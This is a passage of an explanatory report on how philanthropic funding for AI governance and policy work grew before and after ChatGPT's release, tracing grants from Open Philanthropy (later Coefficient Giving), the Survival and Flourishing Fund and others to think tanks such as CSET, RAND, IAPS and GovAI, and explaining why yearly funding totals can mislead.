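# The growth of philanthropic funding for AI governance and policy after ChatGPT

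## What is AI governance philanthropy, and who paid for it before ChatGPT?

AI governance philanthropy is private charitable funding for work on the laws, standards, institutions, company policies and international agreements that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Most of the money goes as grants to think tanks, universities and nonprofits, whose staff write reports, brief officials and train people for government work.

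Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a small group of donors was already paying for AI governance work. They gave mainly because they feared that advanced AI could cause human extinction, permanently disempower humanity, or bring about a comparable catastrophe. Donors and grantmakers with that motive are called existential-risk funders. From 2023, these funders gave far more to policy work. The competing explanations are that politicians had begun to pay attention, that new arguments and evidence about AI had appeared, that a rival funder had collapsed, and that some donors had grown richer. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what the funders supported before 2023.

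### What the money buys

Technical safety research is about how to make an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, and how to find out when it does not. Governance work is about the people and institutions around the system. For example, a technical researcher might devise a test for dangerous abilities, while a governance researcher would ask which agency can require the test and what should happen to a company whose model fails it.

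Two grants from 2022 show the contrast. The FTX Future Fund (2022), a new and very rich grantmaker, gave $1.5 million for Lionel Levine and collaborators in Cornell University's mathematics department to work on the theory of alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. It also gave $1 million to the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, so that a researcher and an assistant could spend three years on AI policy and high-skill immigration.

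Governance grants come in several kinds. The most familiar kind funds think tank research. In 2020, for example, Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field, recommended a grant to the RAND Corporation for work by the researcher Andrew Lohn. It wanted more attention to how anyone could become highly confident that an advanced AI system will behave as expected. Other grants fund placement fellowships, in which a nonprofit recruits specialists and pays them while they work in a legislature, a government agency or a think tank. Open Philanthropy started one in 2021, the Technology Policy Fellowship, for people who knew about AI or biotechnology and wanted to work in US policy.

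International grants fund work ranging from private dialogues between experts from rival states to drafting policy with an intergovernmental body. For example, according to Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy — AI Policy Development at the OECD*, Open Philanthropy recommended €720,000 (about $770,000) for a project with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, to develop policies that could reduce existential risk from AI.

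### The funders in late 2022

Most of the money Open Philanthropy directed came, and still comes, from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so the couple relied on Open Philanthropy to find and judge grants. The arrangement grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017. It took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

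Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists grants totalling about $9.5 million for the second half of 2022. Only about $427,000 of that, less than 5 per cent, went to the grantees most plainly concerned with law and policy, which were The Future Society, the Legal Priorities Project, SaferAI and the Oxford China Policy Lab. The Alignment Research Center, a technical group, received $2,179,000.

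The Long-Term Future Fund operated on an even smaller scale, mostly funding individuals and young organisations. Between January 2022 and April 2023, it paid out $12.16 million across 327 grants, or roughly $37,000 each (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). Many were not recognisably for governance, but some were. The ARM Fund, a later fund from the same grantmaking team, lists two years of support for Noemi Dreksler at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, to survey experts and the public.

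Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises wealthy donors and makes grants on their behalf. In August 2022, Longview and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, announced a joint fund for smaller donors and named GovAI among its likely grantees.

Another funder was the FTX Future Fund, whose money came mainly from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. When it launched in February 2022, it planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including $20 million for AI work of every kind. Fortune (2022) reported a total of $160 million by 1 September. The fund shut down after Bankman-Fried's exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

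These sources of money were hardly independent. The FTX Future Fund gave Longview Philanthropy $15 million to distribute for purposes including nuclear weapons policy. Longview and Giving What We Can told prospective donors that Longview worked closely with Open Philanthropy and similar funders. A think tank that failed to persuade one funder could try another, but the two would often have been in contact.

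### How a grant comes about

Open Philanthropy took a long time to choose causes but made grants fairly quickly. It judged causes by three criteria, which Coefficient Giving (2025) still uses: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little other philanthropists spend on it) and tractability (how much progress more money could bring). Once it had chosen a cause, it left most of the judgement about grants to a specialist called a programme officer.

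Toner described the method in 2016 in *Our Grantmaking So Far*. Programme officers heard about some opportunities through contacts in the field and looked for others themselves. They did not have to show that a project had a track record or a body of evidence behind it. A grant could be justified because a competent person had a reasonable idea but too little money, or because a new organisation could fill an obvious gap in the field. A rule added in 2017 required senior staff to understand and support the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40 per cent, it was enough that they could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The officer could decide the last 10 per cent alone, subject to basic checks.

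There is usually no application form. According to a later description by Open Philanthropy, which includes payment figures for 2023, the process starts with an hour's conversation. The investigator then spends one to three months on the budget, the plan and the likely difficulties, and submits a written case to senior leadership, who generally decide within two weeks. If they give conditional approval, Open Philanthropy sends a formal recommendation to Good Ventures or another funding partner, which carries out legal checks and makes the final decision. Of more than 3,500 grants that Open Philanthropy had formally recommended, over 99.5 per cent went ahead. After payment, the investigator checks in with the grantee, commonly every six months, and a renewal requires a new investigation.

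The later growth has to be understood in light of how few people controlled the money and how fast they could move it. A handful of people could redirect a great deal of money by changing their minds. An ordinary grant was paid roughly two to five months after such a change, though a large or complicated one could take a year or more. A modest grant first discussed in the week ChatGPT appeared could have reached its recipient by the spring of 2023.

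Other funders chose grants differently. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund used the S-Process, short for simulation process. Six recommenders estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn decided how much to defer to each recommender. Software turned these numbers into proposed grants, which he could adjust. The fund designed the system to favour projects that at least one recommender was excited about, even if the others were lukewarm. The FTX Future Fund delegated more, giving over 100 outsiders their own budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. It usually approved their choices within 72 hours.

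### What Open Philanthropy had funded by 2020

The best record of the years before ChatGPT is Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from late 2020. It opens with a philanthropic success in nuclear security. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over a million people working at nuclear facilities. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the danger, and the physicist Ash Carter and others wrote an influential report for it. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who later that year introduced the bill that created the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program. By 2013, the program had helped to dismantle or eliminate more than 7,600 warheads.

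The case appeals to philanthropists because a research grant was followed by a report, a meeting and then hundreds of millions of dollars of public money. It is less clear how much credit the foundations deserve. Nunn later said that the report had an "astounding effect", but Carter recalled, in an account Open Philanthropy reproduced in a footnote, that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he arrived. If so, the report strengthened a plan that might have gone ahead anyway. Open Philanthropy offered the case only as proof that technology governance can matter a great deal, and said it was not suggesting that AI resembles loose nuclear weapons.

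Open Philanthropy focused on transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society would be at least as profound as those of the industrial revolution. Most people working on AI policy considered such effects too speculative or too distant to plan for. This focus also created a problem, because Open Philanthropy did not know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would make a catastrophe less likely or give the lead in AI to countries with lower safety standards. It called this "sign uncertainty", or doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm.

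That doubt can raise the cost of each unit of expected benefit. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 per cent chance of producing nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. If a third of those failures would instead do harm, the grant has a 20 per cent chance of producing −100 units and a 40 per cent chance of producing nothing. Its expected value falls to 40 − 20 = 20 units, at $50,000 per unit. A funder that accepts many grants achieving nothing may still reject one that could do harm.

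Open Philanthropy favoured grants that would be useful whichever policies turned out to be right. It paid for research into how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing, for scholarships and career advice, and for better-informed advice to governments. It also backed some specific aims, such as better methods of assuring that AI systems are safe, and expected much of its funding to go to immediate, tractable issues. But its views were still changing too fast for it to have a concrete list of policy goals.

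The account lists 37 grants made at least partly for the sake of AI governance, with a rough guess at how much of each served that purpose. Counted by year, they look like this:

| Year | Grants listed | Of which more than 90% for AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 0 |
| 2016 | 4 | 1 |
| 2017 | 6 | 3 |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 |
| 2020 | 17 | 14 |

The recipients in 2020 included GovAI, the World Economic Forum, the Wilson Center and the Center for a New American Security. Open Philanthropy's programme was already widening two years before ChatGPT, and any explanation of the growth that starts in November 2022 has to account for that. However, the number of grants is a poor guide to the amount of money given. Open Philanthropy warned that its annual spending in the area fluctuated greatly with staff time and the opportunities it found. It made only two grants in 2019, but one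 of them was the largest of all those counted.

### The bet on Georgetown

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. The promised total averages about $11 million a year. Georgetown announced CSET as the largest centre in the United States devoted to AI and policy.

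Open Philanthropy explained the grant in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected that if AI kept advancing quickly, demands for government action would become more frequent and the results would depend on details nobody could yet foresee, so it wanted good advisers in place beforehand. It also thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority, which would not prevent accidents and might feed an arms race. It had confidence in the founding director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. CSET would write for policymakers, brief them, and prepare its own staff and students for government posts. Helen Toner, who wrote the 2016 account of how Open Philanthropy made grants, was one of its founders.

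Open Philanthropy thought the grant might be premature, because so little was known about advanced AI that useful advice might be impossible. It also worried that CSET could draw attention to AI and so bring on regulation too early, which might do harm. It said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

He did leave, for a White House post in early 2021, but the funding continued. Open Philanthropy added $8 million that January, and in August it recommended a further $38,920,000 over three years, according to Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*. Both 2021 grants were general support, which an organisation may use as it chooses. The three commitments total almost $102 million. Funders with other concerns gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $2 million over two years,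 from November 2019, for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity.

### Waiting for a policy window

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes the kind of work Open Philanthropy was doing at Georgetown. Kingdon asked why governments suddenly act on matters they have ignored for years, and he described three largely separate streams. In the problem stream, a crisis or a new statistic persuades people that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists draft and refine proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and shifts in the public mood. New policy becomes possible when the three meet, during a limited period that Kingdon called a policy window. Someone usually has to join the streams, and he called such people policy entrepreneurs. Windows close, sometimes within weeks, so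 a proposal that isn't ready will probably miss its chance. The Nunn-Lugar programme fits the pattern well. The Soviet collapse created the problem, Carter's report and the senators' own plans provided the proposal, and by Nunn's account a consensus formed in the Senate within three or four weeks.

In these terms, Open Philanthropy had spent seven years on the policy stream, and above all on the people who might later work in it. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes the early AI grants as highly speculative and held back by a shortage of both talent and strategic clarity, at a time when very few other philanthropists took the risks seriously. By the three tests for choosing a cause, AI governance looked important and was certainly neglected, but its tractability was doubtful. A policy window brings, among other things, a sudden rise in tractability. On 30 November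 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free.

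## How much did the money grow, and when?

Total funding for AI safety, including technical research and governance, rose steeply from about 2019 to 2022 and began to do so again in 2025. The first rise was nearly over when ChatGPT appeared. In 2023, when politicians and journalists took up the risks of AI, the largest funder hardly increased its grants, though Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund increased its grants a great deal. Growth in governance funding is harder to date because funders seldom report it separately.

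### The rise before ChatGPT

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that the organisation's grants to reduce global catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. A sevenfold rise over three years averages about 91 per cent a year. The category covers AI, pandemics, and efforts to bring more people into work on such risks. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, too late to have contributed much to this growth.

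For AI alone, the fullest count is McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, last updated in January 2025. Stephen McAleese went through the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and other funders and added up the grants meant to reduce risks from advanced AI, leaving out work on matters such as privacy, fairness and jobs. An early version of the yearly amounts, in which Open Philanthropy's grants dominate, ran as follows, in millions of dollars:

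| 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.6 | 43.2 | 4.3 | 63.8 | 19.6 | 90.8 | 118.7 |

Funding in 2022 was nearly 28 times the 2018 figure but less than twice the 2019 figure. The 2019 figure is high because it evidently includes the whole $55 million that Open Philanthropy promised to CSET, the Georgetown think tank, over five years. Berger's sevenfold rise also starts in 2019, so he was probably counting differently as well as including more causes. Four-year averages are a safer measure. They rose about fivefold, from about $14 million in the first four years in the table to about $73 million in the next four, and all but the last month of that period came before ChatGPT.

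McAleese estimated that the FTX Future Fund also gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, though some recipients may never have received what the fund had promised them. In 2021, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. Counts of grants normally exclude this donation because the institute did not pass most of it on. McAleese estimated that the institute granted about $5 million for AI safety in 2024. The largest increase in money available to the field, as opposed to money granted, probably came in 2021.

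### 2023 and 2024

Open Philanthropy lifted a pause on new commitments to reduce catastrophic risks at the start of 2023. Berger wrote that the expansion that year was "more about staffing than funding". Grants had not increased much, but the organisation had opened a large hiring round so that it could give more later. It badly needed staff because its catastrophic-risk grants had risen sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff handling them had only doubled.

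In March 2024, Berger said that Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double its spending on these risks over the next few years, provided it could find good enough grants. If "a few years" means three, that is growth of about 26 per cent a year, far slower than the 91 per cent a year before ChatGPT. The planned increase was still slightly larger in dollars than the earlier one, because a budget that grows from 1 to 7 gains 6, and doubling it then adds another 7.

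Funding grew slowly at first. According to McAleese, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023 and $63.6 million in 2024, a rise of 38 per cent.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund provides the strongest evidence of a surge right after ChatGPT. Its AI giving rose from about $7 million in 2022 to about $30 million in 2023, though part of that increase is due to McAleese's 2023 total including Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn also funded. The fund's giving to all causes rose less sharply, from roughly $18 million in 2022 to an expected $30–42 million in 2023, which suggests that the fund was moving money towards AI as well as giving more. In 2024 the fund gave $19.86 million in all, including $13.2 million to AI safety, so almost three-quarters of the increase in AI giving had disappeared within a year.

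Smaller funders did not change the overall trend. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, gave about $4.3 million to AI safety in 2023 and $4 million in 2024.

McAleese counted a total of $111.2 million for 2024. That includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation (a government agency), $9.9 million from an OpenAI grants programme, and $3 million from a fund that several AI companies had set up. Without these three sources, the total is $88.3 million, well below the table's $118.7 million for 2022. A reader of the overview had earlier projected $189 million for 2024, including $80 million from Open Philanthropy and $30 million from the Future of Life Institute.

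A second dataset gives a similar result. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) collects the grants of funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. One reader calculated from it that grants for existential risks and the long-term future fell by 13 per cent between 2022 and 2024. The fall may not be real, because the compiler later raised Open Philanthropy's 2024 figure to allow for unpublished grants and warned that the new figure was not comparable with those for earlier years. Still, only a very large correction would show rapid growth over these two years.

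### 2025 and 2026

The clearest evidence of a jump in 2025 is for technical research. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reported that its technical safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The 2025 total is 3.4 times the 2024 total, and both come from the same funder and category. The 2024 figure is slightly uncertain, because Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, had put it at roughly $50 million. Berger also called that spending too slow.

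The best available figure for funding of all AI work comes from Coefficient Giving's public grant lists. For 2025, they show 226 grants totaling about $400 million in the two funds that hold most of its AI grants, Navigating Transformative AI and GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities. That total is plausible given an independent estimate in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) that about half of the money Coefficient Giving moved in 2025 went to catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving moved a little over $1 billion that year, so half would be around $500 million, and pandemic work accounts for much of the gap between that and the $400 million.

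Much of the growth in Moore's figures came through Coefficient Giving. Across the charity evaluators and fundraisers in the survey, the share of money going to catastrophic risks rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to about 30 per cent in 2025. Without Coefficient Giving, it fell from about 20 per cent to about 10 per cent. Moore had no good figures for some donors who give heavily to AI safety, such as the Swiss foundation Macroscopic Ventures, so the real difference is probably smaller.

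The table shows the three funders with the longest run of figures since ChatGPT's release. Amounts are in millions of dollars and cover AI safety funding unless marked otherwise.

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | 46 | 63.6 | about 400 | about 1,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about 30 | 13.2 | about 29 | 20–40 (all causes) |
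| Longview Philanthropy | over 10 (all causes) | about 30 or less | over 60 | about 350 |

The first row exaggerates the jump from 2024 to 2025. McAleese's $63.6 million for 2024 came from grants that were public by January 2025, while the $400 million for 2025 comes from lists compiled well after the year ended, under headings that had changed in the meantime. By these figures, Coefficient Giving's AI grants grew more than sixfold in a year. The evidence that technical grants tripled is much stronger.

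The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $34 million in total in 2025, which brought its AI giving back to about its 2023 level. Anyone who looked only at this fund would see a spike, a slump and a recovery, with little overall growth since 2023.

The numbers for 2026 are forecasts, and some of them are crude. Longview's website listed a running total of $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026. The difference is $177 million for about half a year, and doubling it gives the table's figure of about $350 million. A few large gifts in the spring would make that forecast far too high.

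There is also some reason to doubt the $1 billion expected from Coefficient Giving, which is about as much as it directed to all causes in 2025. In its March 2026 annual letter, the organisation warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would be helping to start organisations that could absorb more money in 2027 and 2028. Either plans changed quickly after that, or the estimate includes pledges that will be paid over several years. But even half that amount would be several times what the organisation gave to AI in either 2023 or 2024.

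### How a yearly total misleads

The commonest distortion comes from grants that last several years. A grants database normally records the whole commitment on the date of the award, although the recipient will spend it gradually. Take a three-year grant of $8,324,325. Divided evenly, it is worth $2,774,775 a year. If the funder made the award on 1 July 2023, the spending by calendar year would look like this:

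| Year | Recorded as a commitment | Spread over the term |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $8,324,325 | $1,387,387.50 |
| 2024 | $0 | $2,774,775 |
| 2025 | $0 | $2,774,775 |
| 2026 | $0 | $1,387,387.50 |

This organisation had twice as much to spend in 2024, even though its support appears to collapse after 2023 in the middle column. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) records a real example, a grant of $11,510,081 over two years to a think tank. The grant counts as $11.5 million for 2025 but pays for about $5.8 million of work a year.

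The same correction changes the trend before ChatGPT. Spreading the $55 million for CSET over its five years, at $11 million each, makes Open Philanthropy's yearly figure rise by about half, from $19.8 million in 2019 to $30.6 million in 2020. Without the correction, it falls from $63.8 million to $19.6 million. Other long grants in the data would need the same treatment, so these estimates are not final either.

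A few very large grants matter more than all the small ones and determine whether a year's total is high or low. McAleese found that Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant was about $257,000, while its average was more than six times that, at about $1.67 million. The largest awards have since grown. Kairos, which runs programmes to train people for AI safety work, has announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving over two years. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) mentions a $160 million grant, Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety, to a research group formed by a merger. That grant exceeds the technical team's total giving in 2025.

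Missing grants are a separate problem, because some never become public and others appear months late. In a comment on *Historical EA funding data*, one reader estimated that Open Philanthropy's database might at the time have lacked as much as half of its catastrophic-risk spending for 2025. Gaps like that can reverse the apparent trend. If a funder gives $100 million in each of two years, but only 90 per cent of the first year's spending and half of the second year's is public, its funding will appear to fall from $90 million to $50 million.

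The database also left out most of the money from donors other than Good Ventures. Berger explained that Open Philanthropy did not want to take credit for grants it had only advised on. These donors supplied about 15 per cent of the funds it raised or directed in 2024, and more than $200 million, or roughly a fifth, in 2025. The money went to all of its causes, and outsiders cannot tell how much was for AI. As these donors' share grows, a count of the public grants will increasingly understate growth in funding.

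Double counting, by contrast, inflates the totals. Open Philanthropy gave $3.1 million to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023, and the fund made $6.67 million in grants. Adding the two funders' totals without adjustment would count up to $3.1 million twice. McAleese's 2024 total includes the National Science Foundation's programme, but Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of that programme's $20 million over two years. Longview and Coefficient Giving advise some of the same kinds of donor and often know of the same projects, so their totals may overlap too. Adding up the columns in the table of funders would therefore be unwise.

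Even with a complete list of grants and no duplicates, someone has to decide what each grant was for. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) assigned one or two causes to each of the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supported that year, based on their websites. Organisations that clearly worked mainly on AI received $28.2 million. Including every organisation that did some AI work raised the total to $30.6 million, and the analysis used the midpoint, $29.4 million, as its estimate. The gap is small because few organisations were hard to classify. Separating governance from technical work with this method would be much harder, since one institute may test models, publish standards for testing them and advise a government on both.

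Larger compilations have to be less precise. Manifund's *Trace*, a public database that draws on more than twenty sources, relies mostly on AI to label grants by cause and uses its makers' best guesses for funders that do not report their donations. It is useful for finding grants, but not accurate enough to measure a change of 10 or 20 per cent from one year to the next.

### Why subtraction does not give the governance total

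It is tempting to find the governance figure by taking technical research away from the AI total. For Coefficient Giving in 2025, that would be:

$400 million − $157 million = $243 million

The result is not a governance figure, partly because the two numbers describe different sets of grants. The $400 million is the total of the public grants in two funds. The $157 million is what the technical team reported giving, and it may include grants that are private or that other donors paid for. It probably does, because the public lists contain only 226 grants and the technical team made more than 200. If all of the technical grants were on the lists, fewer than 26 would be left for the rest of Coefficient Giving's AI work in 2025, which is implausibly few for an organisation with separate teams for governance and for training people.

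If, hypothetically, $50 million of the technical money were missing from the public lists, only $107 million of the $400 million would have been for technical research, and the remainder would rise from $243 million to $293 million.

That remainder would still include a lot besides governance. Open Philanthropy's programme for building up the field paid for courses, career advice, mentoring and events, much of which trained technical researchers. It also supported groups that measure and forecast AI progress, which is useful for both technical and governance work. The GCR Opportunities fund's name covers more than AI. Governance would have received $61 million if it made up a quarter of a $243 million remainder, or $162 million if it made up two-thirds. The published totals are not detailed enough to determine which is closer.

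The method is even less reliable for comparing consecutive years. For 2024, McAleese's $63.6 million minus the $46 million for technical research leaves $17.6 million, which would mean that Coefficient Giving's governance funding grew fourteenfold in a year. Most of that increase probably comes from comparing an incomplete list with a fuller one.

In 2020, Open Philanthropy published a separate list of the grants it had made at least partly for the sake of AI governance. Its later public list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, puts everything under one heading, which makes governance funding harder to identify. For example, it includes $70,000 to improve a test of mathematical ability next to $5,423,018 for the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, and $20,000 in prizes for a programming competition just before $2,995,207 for GovAI.

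Two grants to organisations that plainly work on policy, one to GovAI in February 2025 and one to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in April, come to $14.5 million in commitments. The true total for that year must be higher, but finding it means checking the recipients one by one.

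## Which think tanks were funded, and for what work?

Grants to individual think tanks grew very unevenly after ChatGPT. RAND's largest known award came in 2023, while the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) received most of its money in 2025. Open Philanthropy also stopped supporting the Center for AI Safety and the right-of-centre Foundation for American Innovation, giving each a final payment known as an exit grant. It rarely published its reasons for these decisions.

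The table gives Open Philanthropy's public commitments by year of award, in millions of dollars.

| Organisation | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 16.0 | at least 8.5 | 12.5 |
| IAPS | – | 3.8 | 11.5 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | 3.0 | 3.5 | at least 6.2 |
| Center for AI Safety | 5.9 | – | – |
| Foundation for American Innovation | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |

### RAND

RAND is one of the oldest American think tanks, and it does much of its research for the US government. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, the founding director of CSET. Matheny used the money to start a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*,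 Open Philanthropy made the grant mostly because it admired Matheny's earlier work on technology and security. It also thought RAND was in a good position to use the money.

RAND received a further $10.5 million in October. According to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, Matheny divided it among the training programme, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China. Open Philanthropy counts all of it as spending on risks from advanced AI, although the graduate school and the China centre presumably do much other work.

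Two later gifts were much smaller. Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million in April 2024 and repeated its praise of Matheny, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million in May 2025 for the same four uses as the October 2023 gift. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* lists a September 2025 grant of $10 million over three years for Canary, a project to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and share the findings with policymakers.

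RAND's best-known contribution to AI policy in this period was testimony by Jeff Alstott, who directed its Technology and Security Policy Center. He made six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. President Biden signed an executive order on AI the next month, and Senator Ted Cruz later complained in a letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website (2024) that the order included all six. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Nobody outside RAND can tell whether Open Philanthropy's money paid for the testimony, because the 2023 gifts did not specify what RAND should produce. The link between Open Philanthropy's money and Alstott's work became more direct in August 2024, when Matheny assigned another $6 million from the funder to Alstott's centre, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*.

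### Policy institutes in Washington and Europe

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank for defence and foreign policy, began receiving substantial funding before ChatGPT's release. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance* lists $5,149,398 over three years from July 2022. The next grant, according to Good Ventures, was $8,324,325, also over three years, a rise from about $1.7 million to $2.8 million a year, or 62 per cent. The true rise may have been larger, because the 2022 figure, which Open Philanthropy revised in April 2024, may include money added after the original grant. Both grants were for work on AI policy and governance, and neither came with published reasons.

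The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) grew faster. It studies AI policy and standards, international governance, and compute governance, which uses control over chips and data centres to influence how people develop AI. Open Philanthropy first listed its January 2024 grant to IAPS at $2,916,898, but Good Ventures gives a revised figure of $3,011,895. IAPS received another $828,049 that April, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (April 2024)*. Both grants paid for salaries and running costs, including researcher development.

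In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) received a two-year grant of about $11.5 million, this time as general support, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. That was three times the roughly $3.8 million committed in 2024. If the 2024 grants covered a single year, annual funding from this source rose by only about half, to $5.8 million. Open Philanthropy did not explain the increase.

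CNAS and IAPS worked on some of the same ideas. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), CNAS proposed building mechanisms into AI chips to help governments enforce export controls. Onni Aarne, who co-wrote that report, also co-wrote an IAPS report on how to verify where exported chips are. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks. Members of Congress were already worried about chips being smuggled to China, so the bill might well have been introduced without either report.

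GovAI, which is based in Britain, appears to have received similar amounts in 2023 and 2024 and much more in 2025. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)* records $3 million in general support in May 2023. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* dates the next grant, of $2.5 million, to October 2024, and two more in November added $1 million. Good Ventures lists two general support grants in February 2025 totalling $2,995,207, and Open Philanthropy also gave $441,613 that month to help bring people into the field. Another $2.8 million followed in June for research and for training newcomers, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*. These 2025 grants total $6.2 million, excluding another made in May.

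GovAI's funding may look level for two years only because of how Open Philanthropy recorded one grant. In spring 2024, Open Philanthropy still listed the May 2023 grant at $1.5 million, but by July it had doubled the amount and kept the original date. If the extra $1.5 million was new money in 2024, GovAI's funding rose each year, from $1.5 million in 2023 to $5 million in 2024 and at least $6.2 million in 2025.

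GovAI's Markus Anderljung wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) as lead author, with researchers from many other organisations, including AI companies. The paper proposed safety standards for the most capable models, a duty for developers to report on them to the government, and possibly a licence to develop or release them. Biden's executive order required companies to report their safety tests but did not require a licence.

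The sums for continental Europe were much smaller. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank that promotes international cooperation on advanced AI, received $1,461,194 over two years from April 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance — General Support*. The grant averaged about $730,000 a year, roughly an eighth of what IAPS received from 2025. It was for general support rather than a specific project.

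### The exit grants

The Center for AI Safety does research, trains people for the field and campaigns on extinction risk. Open Philanthropy recommended $5.16 million for it in November 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*, and $4,025,729 in April 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*. An exit grant of $1,866,559, enough for about a year of operations, followed six months later. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* gives no reason for it.

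The timing of the exit grant is odd, because the organisation had just had its greatest success. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading AI researchers, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and made headlines around the world. Disappointment with the statement is unlikely to explain the exit, since Berger listed it among the achievements of Open Philanthropy's grantees in March 2024, five months after the exit grant.

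The Foundation for American Innovation is a think tank on the political right that works on technology and on modernising government. Good Ventures lists a first grant to it of $552,500, made in June 2023, for policy research and advocacy to improve AI safety. Good Ventures made an exit grant of $423,500 for the same purpose in July 2024, again without publishing a reason (*Foundation for American Innovation — Exit Grant*). Neither record specifies a report or bill that the money was meant to produce.

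One possible explanation for that exit is a decision by Good Ventures to leave a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grantmaking, while it continued to increase its grants in most existing areas. *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) announced the decision a month before the exit. By the end of 2024, Good Ventures had also told Open Philanthropy that it did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Open Philanthropy recommended such work to other donors instead, and maintained that good proposals were scarcer than money. A political motive for the exit is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. The decision to leave sub-causes is unlikely to explain the Center for AI Safety's exit grant, which came eight months before the announcement.

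### General support and project money

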